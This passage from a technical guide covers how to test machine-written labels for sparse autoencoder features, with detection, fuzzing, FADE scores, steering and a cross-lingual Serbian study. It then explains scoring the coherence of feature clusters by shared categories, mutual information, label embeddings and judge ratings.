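This test is demanding and uses many tokens. Paulo and colleagues estimate that simulating 100 snippets takes nearly 500,000 input tokens per feature in one version and about 105,000 in the other. The second version needs access to the judge's token probabilities, which providers of the best closed models don't offer.

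In **detection**, the judge decides only whether the feature is active anywhere in a snippet. It sees five shuffled snippets at a time and answers 1 or 0 for each. In **fuzzing**, each snippet has markers around some of its tokens, and the judge answers yes or no to whether the markers are in the right place. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, detection costs about $590 per 100,000 features and fuzzing about $680, compared with $3,600 for the cheaper kind of simulation.

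For their main comparisons, Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating snippets per feature, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 non-activating ones. On an SAE for Gemma 2 9B, randomly assigned labels had a median score of 51% on both tests, about what guessing would give. The real labels had a median of 74% on detection and 76% on fuzzing. A quarter of them scored below 63% on detection, so we should expect about two labels in a cluster of eight features to be not much better than guesses.

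A label can pass one test and fail another. A label about verbs that link a subject to additional information scored 90% on fuzzing but 43% on detection, because almost any sentence contains a linking verb and the label doesn't narrow down which sentences activate the feature. Another label, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 97% on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. In fuzzing, the judge can easily tell a marked web address from a marked ordinary word, but simulation requires it to identify where in the address the feature is active.

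Paulo and colleagues also had people rate how well 81 labels described the marked tokens in about 700 snippets. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Fuzzing and detection take less compute than simulation, and they matched the human ratings about as well or better. Both are worth running on clusters, because detection checks the kind of text and fuzzing checks the tokens, and a cluster may be coherent in only one of these respects.

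### What an accuracy of 71% is worth

Accuracy depends on the mix of test texts. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a widely used benchmark, scores SAEs on eight measures, one of which is a form of detection. For each feature, the detection test uses ten random sequences, the two that activate the feature most, and two more drawn with a probability proportional to their activation. If the random sequences are all inactive, a judge that answers "none" every time gets 10 out of 14 right, or 71%, without reading the label.

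Balanced accuracy avoids this. It averages the share of activating texts that the judge finds and the share of inactive texts that the judge correctly rejects, so a judge that always gives the same answer scores 50%. The two measures can rank labels in opposite orders:

| Judge's answers | Activating texts found | False alarms | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "none" | 0 of 4 | 0 of 10 | 71% | 50% |
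| Finds only the two strongest | 2 of 4 | 0 of 10 | 86% | 75% |
| Finds all, with some false alarms | 4 of 4 | 3 of 10 | 79% | 85% |

Plain accuracy favours narrow labels that cover only a feature's strongest examples, and an explainer tends to write such labels when given only those examples.

It also isn't always safe to assume that a feature is inactive on random sequences. A feature that is active on one token in a thousand, scattered independently, would be active somewhere in about 12% of these 128-token sequences.

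Fourteen texts are also too few to judge a single label. One answer moves the score by 7 percentage points, and for a label whose true accuracy is 85% the standard error is nearly 10 points. With 200 texts it is 2.5. Averaging over the 1,000 features that *SAEBench* samples removes most of this noise, so the benchmark can still compare whole SAEs. But anyone who wants to drop the bad labels from one cluster needs a longer test. (Even a good average needs a baseline: *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an interpretability score of 0.87 for random baselines and 0.90 for trained SAEs.)

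A balanced test set has a different drawback, because real text is not balanced. Suppose a judge using a certain label picks out 90% of the texts that activate the feature and wrongly picks out 5% of the others. On 100 texts of each kind, its accuracy is 92.5%, and 95% of its picks are correct. But if the feature is active in only one text in a thousand, then among 100,000 texts the judge picks out 90 of the 100 activating ones and 4,995 others, so fewer than 2% of its picks are correct. The label describes far more text than the feature responds to, which the balanced test set did not make clear.

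### Close negatives

Random negatives are easy to reject because they rarely have anything to do with the label. Paulo and colleagues point out that if a feature is active on a word only in certain contexts, random text can't expose a label that leaves out those contexts, because the word will hardly ever appear. The problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific.

A feature that activates on leftovers might be labelled "food". The judge correctly accepts all 100 activating snippets. Among 100 random negatives, perhaps two mention food and are wrongly accepted, so accuracy is 99%. If the negatives come from recipes, restaurant reviews and shopping lists instead, the judge may wrongly accept 80 of them, and accuracy falls to 60%. Only the second test shows that the label is too broad.

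Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, test labels on sentences that resemble activating ones but do not activate the feature, because these are more likely to prove a label wrong. They report that these sentences expose biases in existing methods, and that existing explainers tend to write labels that are too broad and to overlook that a feature may respond to several things. To address this, they write each label as a set of separate components and refine it over several rounds, using a search that branches into alternative versions. They say both changes improve the labels.

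Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, had a language model write the counterexamples. They tested features that seemed to detect reasoning and found none that did. Searching for counterexamples is a stricter test than using any fixed set of texts, though it may also produce odd texts that the model under study would seldom receive.

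In work on clusters, the other members are a natural source of close negatives. If the labels "recipes", "leftovers" and "restaurant meals" are good, a judge should be able to use them to tell which snippets activate which feature. Paulo and colleagues similarly propose taking counterexamples from features with similar decoder vectors, and cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of labels could not distinguish such features. Labels that fail this test describe the group and not its members, so agreement among them adds little evidence of coherence, though the cluster may still be coherent.

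Close negatives can also mislead, because feature absorption may leave the "tennis" feature inactive on a picture of a racket. The judge will say that the picture fits the label and be marked wrong. A low score on close negatives may therefore be due to a gap in the feature rather than a bad label, and finding out requires looking at the failed examples.

### FADE's four measures

A single score can't distinguish a label that is too broad from one that covers only half of what a feature does. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores each label in four ways, usually with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

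**Clarity** is a test of whether the label is precise enough to activate the feature on purpose. The judge writes new texts from the label alone. The test then compares the feature's activations on these texts, $A_c$, with its activations on ordinary texts, $A_n$:

$$G = \left|\,2 \cdot \frac{\#\{(a_c, a_n) : a_c > a_n\}}{|A_c|\,|A_n|} - 1\,\right|$$

The fraction is the share of pairs in which the written text activates the feature more strongly. A share of one half gives a score of 0, and a share of 1 gives a score of 1. The absolute value accounts for neurons that represent a concept by a negative activation. Applied literally to SAE features, the formula gives a perfect score of 1 to a feature that is inactive on every text, because that feature wins no pairs. Counting each tie as half a win fixes this.

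**Responsiveness** uses the same formula on natural texts. The judge rates whether each text expresses the concept clearly, partly or not at all, and the calculation excludes the partial cases. This is sensible because GPT-4o-mini agreed with the stronger GPT-4o on only 45% of the partial cases, compared with 93% of the texts without the concept.

**Purity** is computed from the same rated texts but measures whether texts that don't express the concept also activate the feature strongly. It is the average precision of the texts ranked from strongest to weakest activation. At each text that expresses the concept, one calculates the share of texts up to and including that one that express it, then averages these shares.

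Responsiveness and purity are both needed because a feature can score high on one and low on the other. Suppose a feature is labeled "buffers" and 10 of 1,000 texts are about buffers. The feature activates most strongly on ten texts about Buffy, followed by the ten about buffers. Each text about buffers still outranks 980 of the 990 others, so responsiveness is 0.98. Purity is only 0.33, the average of the share of correct texts in the ranking down to each text about buffers (1/11, 2/12 and so on up to 10/20).

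**Faithfulness** is about what the feature causes. The test runs the model on random texts while setting the feature to several different strengths, and the judge rates how often the continuations express the concept in the label. If $R_0$ is that share with the feature switched off and $R_{\max}$ the highest share at any strength, then

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\, 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

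With shares of 2% and 21%, the score is 0.19.

The pattern of scores helps diagnose what is wrong with a label. One feature was active on the expression "under someone's belt", but its label was just "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high because the label was close, but clarity was low because texts about belts don't activate the feature. Another label named the main concept of a feature that also responded to other things, and only the purity score revealed this. A label that was far too broad scored low on both responsiveness and purity.

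Puri and colleagues tested 1,000 random features from an SAE with about 16,000 features on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. Their own labels averaged 0.57 for clarity, 0.78 for responsiveness and 0.69 for purity, but only 0.17 for faithfulness. Many SAE features had the "belt" pattern. The label for such a feature may be good enough to place it in a broad group, but not to decide whether it duplicates another feature in that group.

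For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, the 10% of features with the best simulation-type scores had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the full sample, and their purity was worse. Selecting labels by a single score can therefore favour features that respond to several things.

### What a label names and what the feature causes

The low faithfulness scores do not necessarily mean the labels are bad. A label written from activating texts describes what comes before the feature's activity, which can differ from the feature's effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. Its label, written from activating texts, scored only 60% on detection because the texts have little in common except that a word about reputation is likely to come next.

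To score labels of effects, they steer the model, which means adding to the feature's activity while the model writes. A judge then reads the steered text $i$ and an unsteered text $g$, and the score is how much more probable the label $z$ becomes after reading the steered one:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid i)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid g)\right]$$

Strong steering can make any model repeat one word, which is very easy to label, so features are compared only at equal steering strength, measured by how far steering shifts the model's next-token probabilities. In layer 32, features with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher steering scores on average. So some features that look meaningless from their activating texts have an effect that is easy to name.

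Puri and colleagues found the same trade-off when they compared four kinds of labels. Labels based on the words that a feature directly promotes had the best faithfulness, 0.29 against 0.21 for the team's own labels, and the worst clarity, 0.38 against 0.57.

A steering grid applies this to a cluster by steering each member at several strengths and having the judge rate the output for every label in the cluster, not only the member's own. For example, a feature that is active on text about Texas but makes the model say "Austin" passes detection with the label "Texas". In the grid, the ratings for "Austin" rise with the strength, while those for "Texas" may hardly change. If all ratings rise together at high strength, the judge is probably being lenient or the text is breaking down. *FADE* does not check whether the steered text still makes sense, and it takes the best result over all strengths,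 so reading some of the output is worthwhile. *FADE* also misses features that work by suppressing a concept.

### Two informal tests of public labels

Some of the more pessimistic claims about machine-written labels trace back to small experiments on internet forums. An early one used pattern matching to compare sentences about 111 animal words with 555 labels from Gemma Scope. Most of the labels looked irrelevant to the animals. This result is hard to interpret and is best treated as an early warning, because pattern matching can reject a good label that uses different words for the concept. A sentence about a horse also activates features for grammar and punctuation, whose labels shouldn't mention animals. The test also covered only the last layer, where many features have more to do with the next word than with the current one.

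A later test took 40 features from Gemma 3 and used an embedding model to compare each label with texts that do and don't activate the feature. About 40% of the labels were further from the activating texts than from the non-activating ones, while labels chosen at random would be expected to fail about 50% of the time. With only 40 features, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 55%, so the true failure rate could be as high as for random labels or much lower.

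Embedding distance is a weak test of a label in any case. Paulo and colleagues used it to score labels by the chance that an activating text is closer to the label than a non-activating one. The score's correlation with human ratings was only 0.32, less than half that of fuzzing. One label about logical operators and conjunctions, such as "plus", had a good simulation score of 0.73 but an embedding score of 0.43, which is worse than chance. The embedding score was low because a sentence containing "plus" doesn't resemble a description of conjunctions. In their larger sample, the median embedding score was about 0.68, and fewer than a quarter of labels scored below 0.57. This suggests that a 40% failure rate is not typical, although the models and the exact measure differ.

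### Labels in other languages, scripts and wordings

All these tests normally use the kind of text the label came from, which is mostly English. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested whether labels still hold when the same content appears in another form. Serbian is useful for this because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed rule converts one into the other without changing the words.

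The test used 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, each with a reworded version that native speakers had checked. Gemma-3-27B processed the sentences, and an SAE with about 16,000 features showed which features were active on the last token. Karne kept a feature for a given sentence only if it was active on both the English original and the reworded Russian version, and if its label described a meaning instead of a form such as "Cyrillic characters". The miss rate is the share of these pairs of feature and sentence in which the feature is inactive on another version:

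| Layer (of 62) | English, reworded | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the average for Serbian was 30.1%, about four times the rate for reworded English. The same features were inactive on unrelated sentences 77% to 96% of the time, so most of them respond to content. One feature, labeled "Olympic athletes", was active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic-script Serbian.

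The gap between Serbian and English somewhat overstates the problem. Features had to be active in English and Russian to be selected, which gives those languages an advantage, and Karne describes the differences between languages as upper bounds. Checking only the last token adds uncertainty, because a translation may end on a different word and the feature may have been active earlier in the sentence. The comparison between the two Serbian alphabets is less affected by these problems, because neither alphabet had a selection advantage and the words and their order are identical. Even so, features at layer 53 missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin, with a 95% interval of 1.23 to 1.48. Cyrillic Serbian is probably the rarest of the four forms in the training data, which would explain the order of the miss rates.

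Karne checked 60 misses by hand and judged that 92% of the labels described the feature's strongest examples at least partly, but that the labeled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the sentences the feature missed. In the other 42%, the label had already failed in English, because the feature was active on a sentence without the concept. If the same share holds at layer 53, true failures to carry a concept over into Serbian make up about 17% of the pairs there, not 30%. This split is rough because one person did the rating and could see which alphabet was involved. Still, it suggests that some misses occur because the feature doesn't respond to the labeled concept in Serbian, and others because the label describes only part of what the feature responds to.

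A coherence score computed for a cluster from English text applies only to English. Two features labeled "diseases and conditions" may be active together in English but not in Serbian, and a reader could not tell this from the labels.

### How much the pipeline matters

The same feature gets different labels from different pipelines. Puri and colleagues varied one choice at a time for SAE features in Gemma-2-2B:

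| Change | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer: Llama 3.2 1B → GPT-4o | 0.39 → 0.61 | 0.56 → 0.80 | 0.35 → 0.73 |
| Public Neuronpedia labels → their own | 0.43 → 0.57 | 0.67 → 0.78 | 0.60 → 0.69 |
| Worked examples in the prompt: 0 → 20 | 0.53 → 0.61 | 0.76 → 0.81 | 0.70 → 0.73 |
| Activating texts shown: 5 → 50 | 0.56 → 0.60 | 0.77 → 0.79 | 0.67 → 0.71 |
| Dictionary size: 16,000 → 65,000 | 0.57 → 0.46 | 0.78 → 0.71 | 0.69 → 0.66 |

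The choice of explainer matters most, though the smallest model often failed to produce an answer in the right format. Once the explainer is reasonably capable, using a better one brings only small gains. GPT-4o-mini reached 0.58 for clarity and 0.70 for purity. Scores drop as dictionaries get larger, which is a concern for clusters because the split features of large dictionaries most need grouping.

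Small changes in an average can hide large changes in individual labels. The food feature's label, for example, became useless when only the choice of examples changed. Explainers also differ in the kind of label they write. At layer 53 in Karne's study, a classifier rejected 45% of Claude Sonnet's labels as not being about meaning, but only 30% of Gemini Flash Lite's labels for nearly the same features. A coherence measure based on topics would therefore have more usable labels if Gemini had written them, even with the features unchanged.

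Results also vary randomly between runs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin scored the same SAE repeatedly with different random seeds and found more noise in the *SAEBench* measures than researchers had assumed. The simplest protection is to label each feature two or three times, with different examples and preferably different explainers, and check whether the verdict on the cluster stays the same. It also helps to save the labels with the scores. Neuronpedia, the public directory from which many researchers take their labels, can replace a label without a version number or date, so a later check may be testing different text.

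## Measuring coherence by labels

Labels that predict their own features well are a reasonable basis for scoring a cluster. The method that takes the least work is to sort the features into categories once, then count how many members of each cluster share a category. Averaging the similarity between label embeddings requires no categories, but the result is harder to interpret. Having a judge rate or name every cluster takes the most work.

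### Counting shared categories

Counting requires a category for every feature in the dictionary, including those outside the cluster. In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026), GPT-4 sorted features into five types: semantic, syntactic, lexical, prediction and other. Two graduate students then checked 500 features per layer. Overall disagreement was 14%, and the students moved 11% of the features that GPT-4 had called semantic to another type. These errors add up, as wrong labels do. If errors are independent and occur at the 14% rate, all ten features in a perfectly coherent cluster will get the right category only 22% of the time.

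The simplest score is purity, the share of members in the cluster's most common category. For a cluster $C$ with $n$ members, of which $n_h$ are in category $h$, it is

$$P(C) = \frac{1}{n}\max_h n_h$$

A cluster of ten with seven food features has a purity of 0.7, whatever the other three are. Entropy takes the others into account:

$$H(C) = -\sum_h \frac{n_h}{n}\log_2 \frac{n_h}{n}$$

Entropy is 0 when all members of a cluster share a category and grows as they spread across more categories. If a cluster has seven food features and three travel features, its entropy is 0.88 bits, and if the other three come from three different categories, it is 1.36 bits. Research on document clustering often reports both purity and entropy, and *Arabic text summarization based on latent semantic analysis* (2013) calls entropy the more comprehensive score because it uses the whole distribution. Lower entropy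 counts as better, which isn't always right for features. The seven food and three travel features have the lower entropy but look like two clusters that an algorithm merged by mistake, while the seven food features with three unrelated ones are a single cluster with a few features that don't belong.

### How much purity arises by chance

Neither score takes account of how common each category is in the dictionary. If a share $q$ of all features is about food, the probability that a random set of $n$ features contains at least $k$ food features is

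$$\Pr(X \ge k) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\, q^j (1-q)^{n-j}$$

The probability of getting seven or more out of ten by chance is 0.17 if half the dictionary is about food, and about 8 in 100 million if 5% is. A purity of 0.7 is therefore hardly evidence of coherence in the first case, but strong evidence in the second.

This calculation assumes that food was chosen in advance as the category of interest. Purity uses whichever category is most common in the cluster, so one has to add the probabilities for all categories. Adding is exact here because two categories can't both have seven of the ten members. If half the dictionary is about food and the other half about travel, the probability that a random cluster reaches a purity of 0.7 doubles to 0.34. With twenty categories of 5% each, it is still below 2 in a million.

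A small probability doesn't guarantee a coherent cluster, because the probability also depends on the cluster's size. If half the dictionary is about food, a cluster of 100 features has a probability of only 0.03 of containing 60 or more food features by chance, yet its share of food features is only slightly above the dictionary's. If all three features in a cluster belong to a category that covers half the dictionary, the probability is 0.125, the lowest possible for that category in a cluster of three. Reporting the ratio of the cluster's share to the base rate as well therefore helps. When seven of a cluster's ten features belong to a category, the ratio is 1.4 with a base rate of 50% and 14 with a base rate of 5%.

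The base rate should come from the features that could have ended up in the cluster. Geography features, for example, are far more common among the features active on a question about Dallas than in the whole dictionary. The formula also treats cluster members as independent draws. If feature splitting has produced five near-copies of one food feature, all five will be in the food category but provide little more evidence than one.

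In *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026) compared three ways of clustering features, and their results show how much the base rate can matter. They sorted 2,048 features from one layer of GPT-2 Small into symbolic, alphabetic, numeric or mixed, based on the characters in each feature's most frequent tokens. They then formed ten clusters with each method. Overall purity was 0.754 for clustering by decoder similarity, 0.760 for clustering by graphs of which tokens occur together near strong activations, and 0.854 for clustering by simple token counts.

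In the decoder clusters, the purity of the mainly symbolic clusters was also 0.754, and no cluster was mainly alphabetic. The most likely explanation is that all ten clusters were mainly symbolic. If so, the overall purity equals the share of symbolic features in the sample, and a single cluster of all 2,048 features would have the same score. The graph method's lead of 0.006 amounts to about 12 features, and Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues advise caution about a difference that small.

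The mainly alphabetic clusters from the graph method have a purity of 0.516. If three quarters of the features are symbolic, at most a quarter can be alphabetic, so this purity is at least twice the base rate. That makes these clusters better evidence of structure than the decoder clusters, despite their lower purity. The 0.854 for token counts is harder to trust, because the categories came from the same tokens as the clusters.

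### Scoring a whole clustering

Purity and entropy apply to one cluster. Mutual information applies to a complete division of the dictionary into clusters, and it has the base rates built in. With $N$ features in total, $n_C$ of them in cluster $C$, $p_{h|C}$ the share of category $h$ in that cluster and $q_h$ its share in the dictionary, it is

$$I = \sum_C \frac{n_C}{N} \sum_h p_{h|C} \log_2 \frac{p_{h|C}}{q_h}$$

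The inner sum measures how far a cluster's mix of categories differs from the dictionary's, and is zero if the two are the same. If the only categories are food and non-food, the cluster with seven food features out of ten scores 0.12 bits when half the dictionary's features are about food and 2.17 bits when 5% are.

Mutual information has no fixed upper limit, so researchers usually divide it by the average entropy of the two groupings. Let $H(U)$ be the entropy of the categories over the whole dictionary and $H(V)$ that of the clusters. Normalized mutual information is then

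$$\mathrm{NMI} = \frac{2I}{H(U) + H(V)}$$

It runs from 0 to 1, but random clusters don't score 0 if there are many of them. Take 100 features in ten equal categories and pair them up at random. Every pair has a purity of at least 0.5, and the average is about 0.55. The normalized mutual information is about 0.54, which looks respectable for a grouping with no information in it. Adjusted mutual information removes this effect by subtracting the value expected by chance, $\mathbb{E}[I]$, given the sizes of the clusters and categories:

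$$\mathrm{AMI} = \frac{I - \mathbb{E}[I]}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(H(U) + H(V)\right) - \mathbb{E}[I]}$$

This version of the score is about 0 for the random pairs. It is the safest of these scores for comparing clusterings with different numbers of clusters, since splitting clusters can raise purity but never lower it. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses it to test whether items that people put in the same category also cluster together in a model's representations.

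All of these scores depend on the category scheme. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) clustered mathematics problems by SAE activity and compared the clusters with the dataset's own topics. Purity was only 0.11 and normalized mutual information was 0.09. Some clusters had a clear topic, such as combinatorics or integration, but they also differed in solution length, problem format and reliance on proofs. The low scores show only that the clusters don't follow the topic list. Likewise, a cluster of features for Texan politics, sport and weather is impure if the categories are topics but pure if they are places.

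### Averaging the similarity of label embeddings

Embeddings need no fixed list of categories. A text-embedding model turns each label $\ell_i$ into a vector $e(\ell_i)$, which replaces the feature's own vector $w_i$ in the mean pairwise cosine. For example, Zhang and Wang use sentence-BERT, which represents each label by 384 numbers. As with images, the raw value depends on the embedding model, so it has to be compared with the average for random pairs of labels from the same dictionary.

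Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use label similarity to filter out obvious matches. They search for pairs of features that are active together surprisingly often, and keep only those whose labels have a similarity below 0.2, which excludes pairs like "dog" and "pet". This works as a filter because a few wrong exclusions do little harm. Errors matter more in a coherence score, and label embeddings reflect several things besides meaning.

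Explainers tend to reuse stock openings such as "mentions of" or "terms related to". A shared opening adds a common component to the embeddings of the labels that use it, which raises the cosine similarities between them. If the whole dictionary uses the same opening, comparing with random pairs removes most of the effect. If only some labels use it, perhaps because they come from a different explainer or an older prompt, those features will seem to belong together. Removing the opening and recomputing the score is an easy check.

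Long labels that list several possible meanings may look more alike than short, precise ones, because Sentence-BERT normally averages the vectors of a label's tokens. If tokens from unrelated labels typically have a cosine of 0.1 with each other, the averages of two sets of three tokens have a cosine of 0.25, and those of two sets of thirty have 0.77. Training reduces this effect, so real differences should be much smaller. The bias is still a concern because an explainer often writes a long list when it has found no single meaning.

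A label about dogs and a label about animals are close in embedding space, but the features they describe differ in generality. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) took six features and found the ten nearest neighbours of each, once by label embedding and once by decoder vector. The closest neighbours by label had labels that nearly paraphrased the original, but the features differed widely on the paper's measure of abstractness. The neighbours by decoder vector didn't always share the topic but had similar levels of abstractness. Six features are only an illustration, but a cluster with a high label score could still mix a parent feature with its children, or features for single words with features for whole themes.

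**Negation.** An embedding model will usually place "medical terms, excluding drug names" close to "drug names in medical texts" because the labels share most of their words and their topic, even though the features they describe should never be active on the same token. Opposites such as "rising prices" and "falling prices" cause the same problem. Whether grouping such labels is an error depends on the purpose of the cluster. The two price features belong together in a map of economics, but not in a supernode that is supposed to have one effect on the output.

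All four can be tested on a few labels before scoring any clusters. The test compares the embedding of each label with those of a paraphrase, a longer version, a broader version and a negated version. If the negated version is closer to the original than the paraphrase is, the embedding model is a poor choice for that dictionary.

Label embeddings can also help detect descriptive collisions. *SAEExplainer* (2026) defines a rate for this. It takes $\mathcal{D}$, the 10% of feature pairs with the least similar decoder vectors, and computes the share whose labels are nevertheless among the 10% most similar:

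$$\mathrm{FSSR} = \frac{\left|\{(i,j) \in \mathcal{D} : s^{text}_{ij} \ge q^{text}_{90}\}\right|}{|\mathcal{D}|} \times 100\%$$

Here $s^{text}_{ij}$ is the cosine of the two label embeddings and $q^{text}_{90}$ is its 90th percentile over all pairs. If labels were unrelated to decoder vectors, the rate would be 10%, so a good explainer should score well below that. Because the threshold is relative, an explainer that makes all its labels vaguer by the same amount also raises the 90th percentile, and its score may hardly change.

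### Two designs for judge ratings

A judge that reads the labels can recognise negations and stock phrases. Having the judge score pairs of labels is a modest improvement on embeddings. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-5 compare feature labels against known differences between datasets, giving 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for no relation. Scoring every pair in a cluster of ten this way would take 45 judgments. More commonly, the judge assesses the whole set of items at once, and two papers from 2026 do this carefully for single features.

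*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) tested whether an SAE with far fewer learned decoder values still finds interpretable features. It sampled 25 features from each of three SAEs (standard, moderately compressed and extremely compressed). For each feature, two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, saw a dashboard of the 15 snippets that activated it most, with the active token highlighted. The dashboards had anonymous numbers, so the judges didn't know which SAE a feature came from. Each judge rated each dashboard three times on a scale from 1 (unrelated activations) to 5 (a clear unifying theme). Each judge also proposed a concept of one to three words or answered "no clear concept".

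| SAE | Mean rating | 95% interval | Features given a concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.59 | 3.21 to 3.96 | 25 of 25 |
| Moderately compressed | 3.72 | 3.34 to 4.06 | 24 of 25 |
| Extremely compressed | 2.83 | 2.43 to 3.27 | 21 of 25 |

The rank correlation between the two judges' ratings was 0.74, so they largely agreed on which features were more coherent. The three repeats add little evidence, because at temperature 0 a model gives nearly the same answer each time.

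Only 5 of the 75 features got the result "no clear concept", though the paper gives no rule for combining the six answers per feature. Four of the five came from the extremely compressed SAE. Its average rating was below the middle of the scale, yet 84% of its features got a concept, so judges evidently name concepts even for features they don't consider very coherent. The evaluation had no dashboards of randomly chosen snippets, so it isn't clear how often the judges would have named a concept for those.

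The ratings also distinguished the SAEs better than the names did. The 0.76-point gap between the standard and the extremely compressed SAE is about 2.6 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But a difference between 25 and 21 named features out of 25 would arise by chance about one time in nine.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, gave each feature a yes-or-no verdict without using activating examples. To find the tokens that a feature promotes most, they multiplied its decoder vector by the matrix that turns the model's final activation into scores for the next token. In half of the tests, they used the encoder vector to find the input tokens that the feature detects. An automatic rule then classed a feature as semantic if its top tokens were spelled alike, had similar embeddings and stood out clearly from the rest.

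To check the rule, Llama-3-70B-Instruct was given the top five tokens of each feature and asked whether they express one coherent meaning. The prompt defines a coherent meaning as forms of one word, the same word in different scripts or languages, or a closely related group such as planets. It includes three positive worked examples (forms of "pull", a set with Alaska, Anchorage and Juneau, and a set of colours) and three negative ones (function words with punctuation, fragments of code, and unrelated words from several languages). Sharing only a few letters does not count as coherence, so a list of "buffer", "buff" and "Buffy" should fail.

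Liu and Deng measured agreement between judge and rule with Cohen's kappa, which corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The mean was 0.83. Half of the features in each sample had passed the rule, so $p_e$ is 0.5 and the raw agreement was about 92%. But the samples contained only features that met all three criteria or failed all three, which left out the borderline cases where one would expect most of the disagreement.

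The judge's strictness also varied with the model and token type. For output tokens in Gemma-2-9B, it accepted 95% of the features that passed the rule and 14% of those that failed. For input tokens in Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 80% and less than 1%. Errors by either the judge or the rule could explain the disagreements, but an error rate measured on one model can't be assumed to hold for another.

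### Rating a whole cluster

Both designs rate single features. Rating a cluster differs in several ways, first in the amount of material. A cluster of ten features with 15 snippets each has 150 snippets to read. Reading only the ten labels is much easier, but errors in them carry over to the rating, which may be of little use if the judge is also the model that wrote the labels. Showing the judge a few snippets per feature is a reasonable compromise. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) uses a grouping prompt that gives a model each feature's activating texts and the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses, with instructions to treat the texts as the gold standard and the tokens as confirmation. The same material would also suit a judge.

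A low rating also becomes ambiguous, because the members may be noisy, or each may be clear but unrelated to the others. Rating every member separately, as Mendoza-Smith did, and then rating the cluster as a whole distinguishes these two cases.

One odd snippet out of 15 hardly matters for a feature, but one wrong member in a supernode may be the feature that drives the output. The prompt should therefore state whether a single exception means a "no" or lowers the score by one point, so that every judge applies the same rule.

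The judge also needs to see some features from outside the group, because a shared theme counts only if other features lack it. The negative worked examples need to be harder. Groups of function words or code fragments are easy to reject, but clustering algorithms rarely produce groups that bad. A better negative example would be a group that combines swimming pools with billiards, or one made up of three astronomical acronyms that merely look alike.

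### A scale, a verdict or a name

A rating scale suits comparisons between clustering methods or SAEs, where small differences in the average matter. A score such as 3 has no fixed meaning, so it helps to describe the points on the scale. *fmxcoders* (2026) has GPT-4o-mini score single features from 0 to 1, and the prompt defines 0.5 as a loose or partial thematic connection. The prompt also asks for a second score for surface patterns, and a feature counts as semantic only if it scores above 0.7 for meaning and below 0.3 for surface patterns. For clusters, the second score would identify groups based on spelling or punctuation.

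A yes-or-no verdict is better than a scale when someone has to decide which of several thousand clusters to keep. It requires a clear definition of what counts as coherent, and comparing it with human verdicts on a sample gives estimates of the false positive and false negative rates. But it doesn't distinguish a barely acceptable cluster from an excellent one, so detecting a difference between methods takes many more clusters than it would with a scale.

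A free name is the natural choice when people will see it, for example on a node in a circuit diagram. Unlike a rating, it also shows what the judge thinks the members share. A cluster named "words in sentences" has failed even if it was rated 4. The way the name is produced also matters. *ConceptViz* (2025), a tool for exploring SAE features, combines all labels in a cluster into one document and interprets that. With 90 clusters in a dictionary of 16,000 features, such a document would contain about 180 labels, and a frequent but uninformative word could easily dominate it. Jiang and colleagues, who cluster documents rather than features, look for what is more common inside a cluster than outside it and have a language model write the description from that.

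Since a judge will name almost anything, the name needs a test of its own. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) sorts sentences from models' reasoning into categories and gives a language model the title and description of each category. The model then has to tell sentences that belong to the category from sentences that don't, and the score is F1. The superfeature labels of O'Neill and colleagues went through a similar test. For a cluster of features, the judge would get the name and a shuffled list of members and outsiders. With precision $p$, the share of accepted features that are members, and recall $r$, the share of members that the judge accepts,

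$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p + r}$$

With ten members and ten outsiders, a judge that accepts everything gets an F1 score of 0.67, so a useful name should score higher than that. Precision and recall are more informative than F1, which combines them. For example, the name "food" might lead the judge to accept all ten members but also six outsiders, for an F1 of 0.77. The name "restaurant meals" might lead it to accept six members and no outsiders, for an F1 of 0.75. Although the scores are similar, "food" is too broad, whereas "restaurant meals" may be a good name for a smaller cluster.

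## Intruder tests that need no labels

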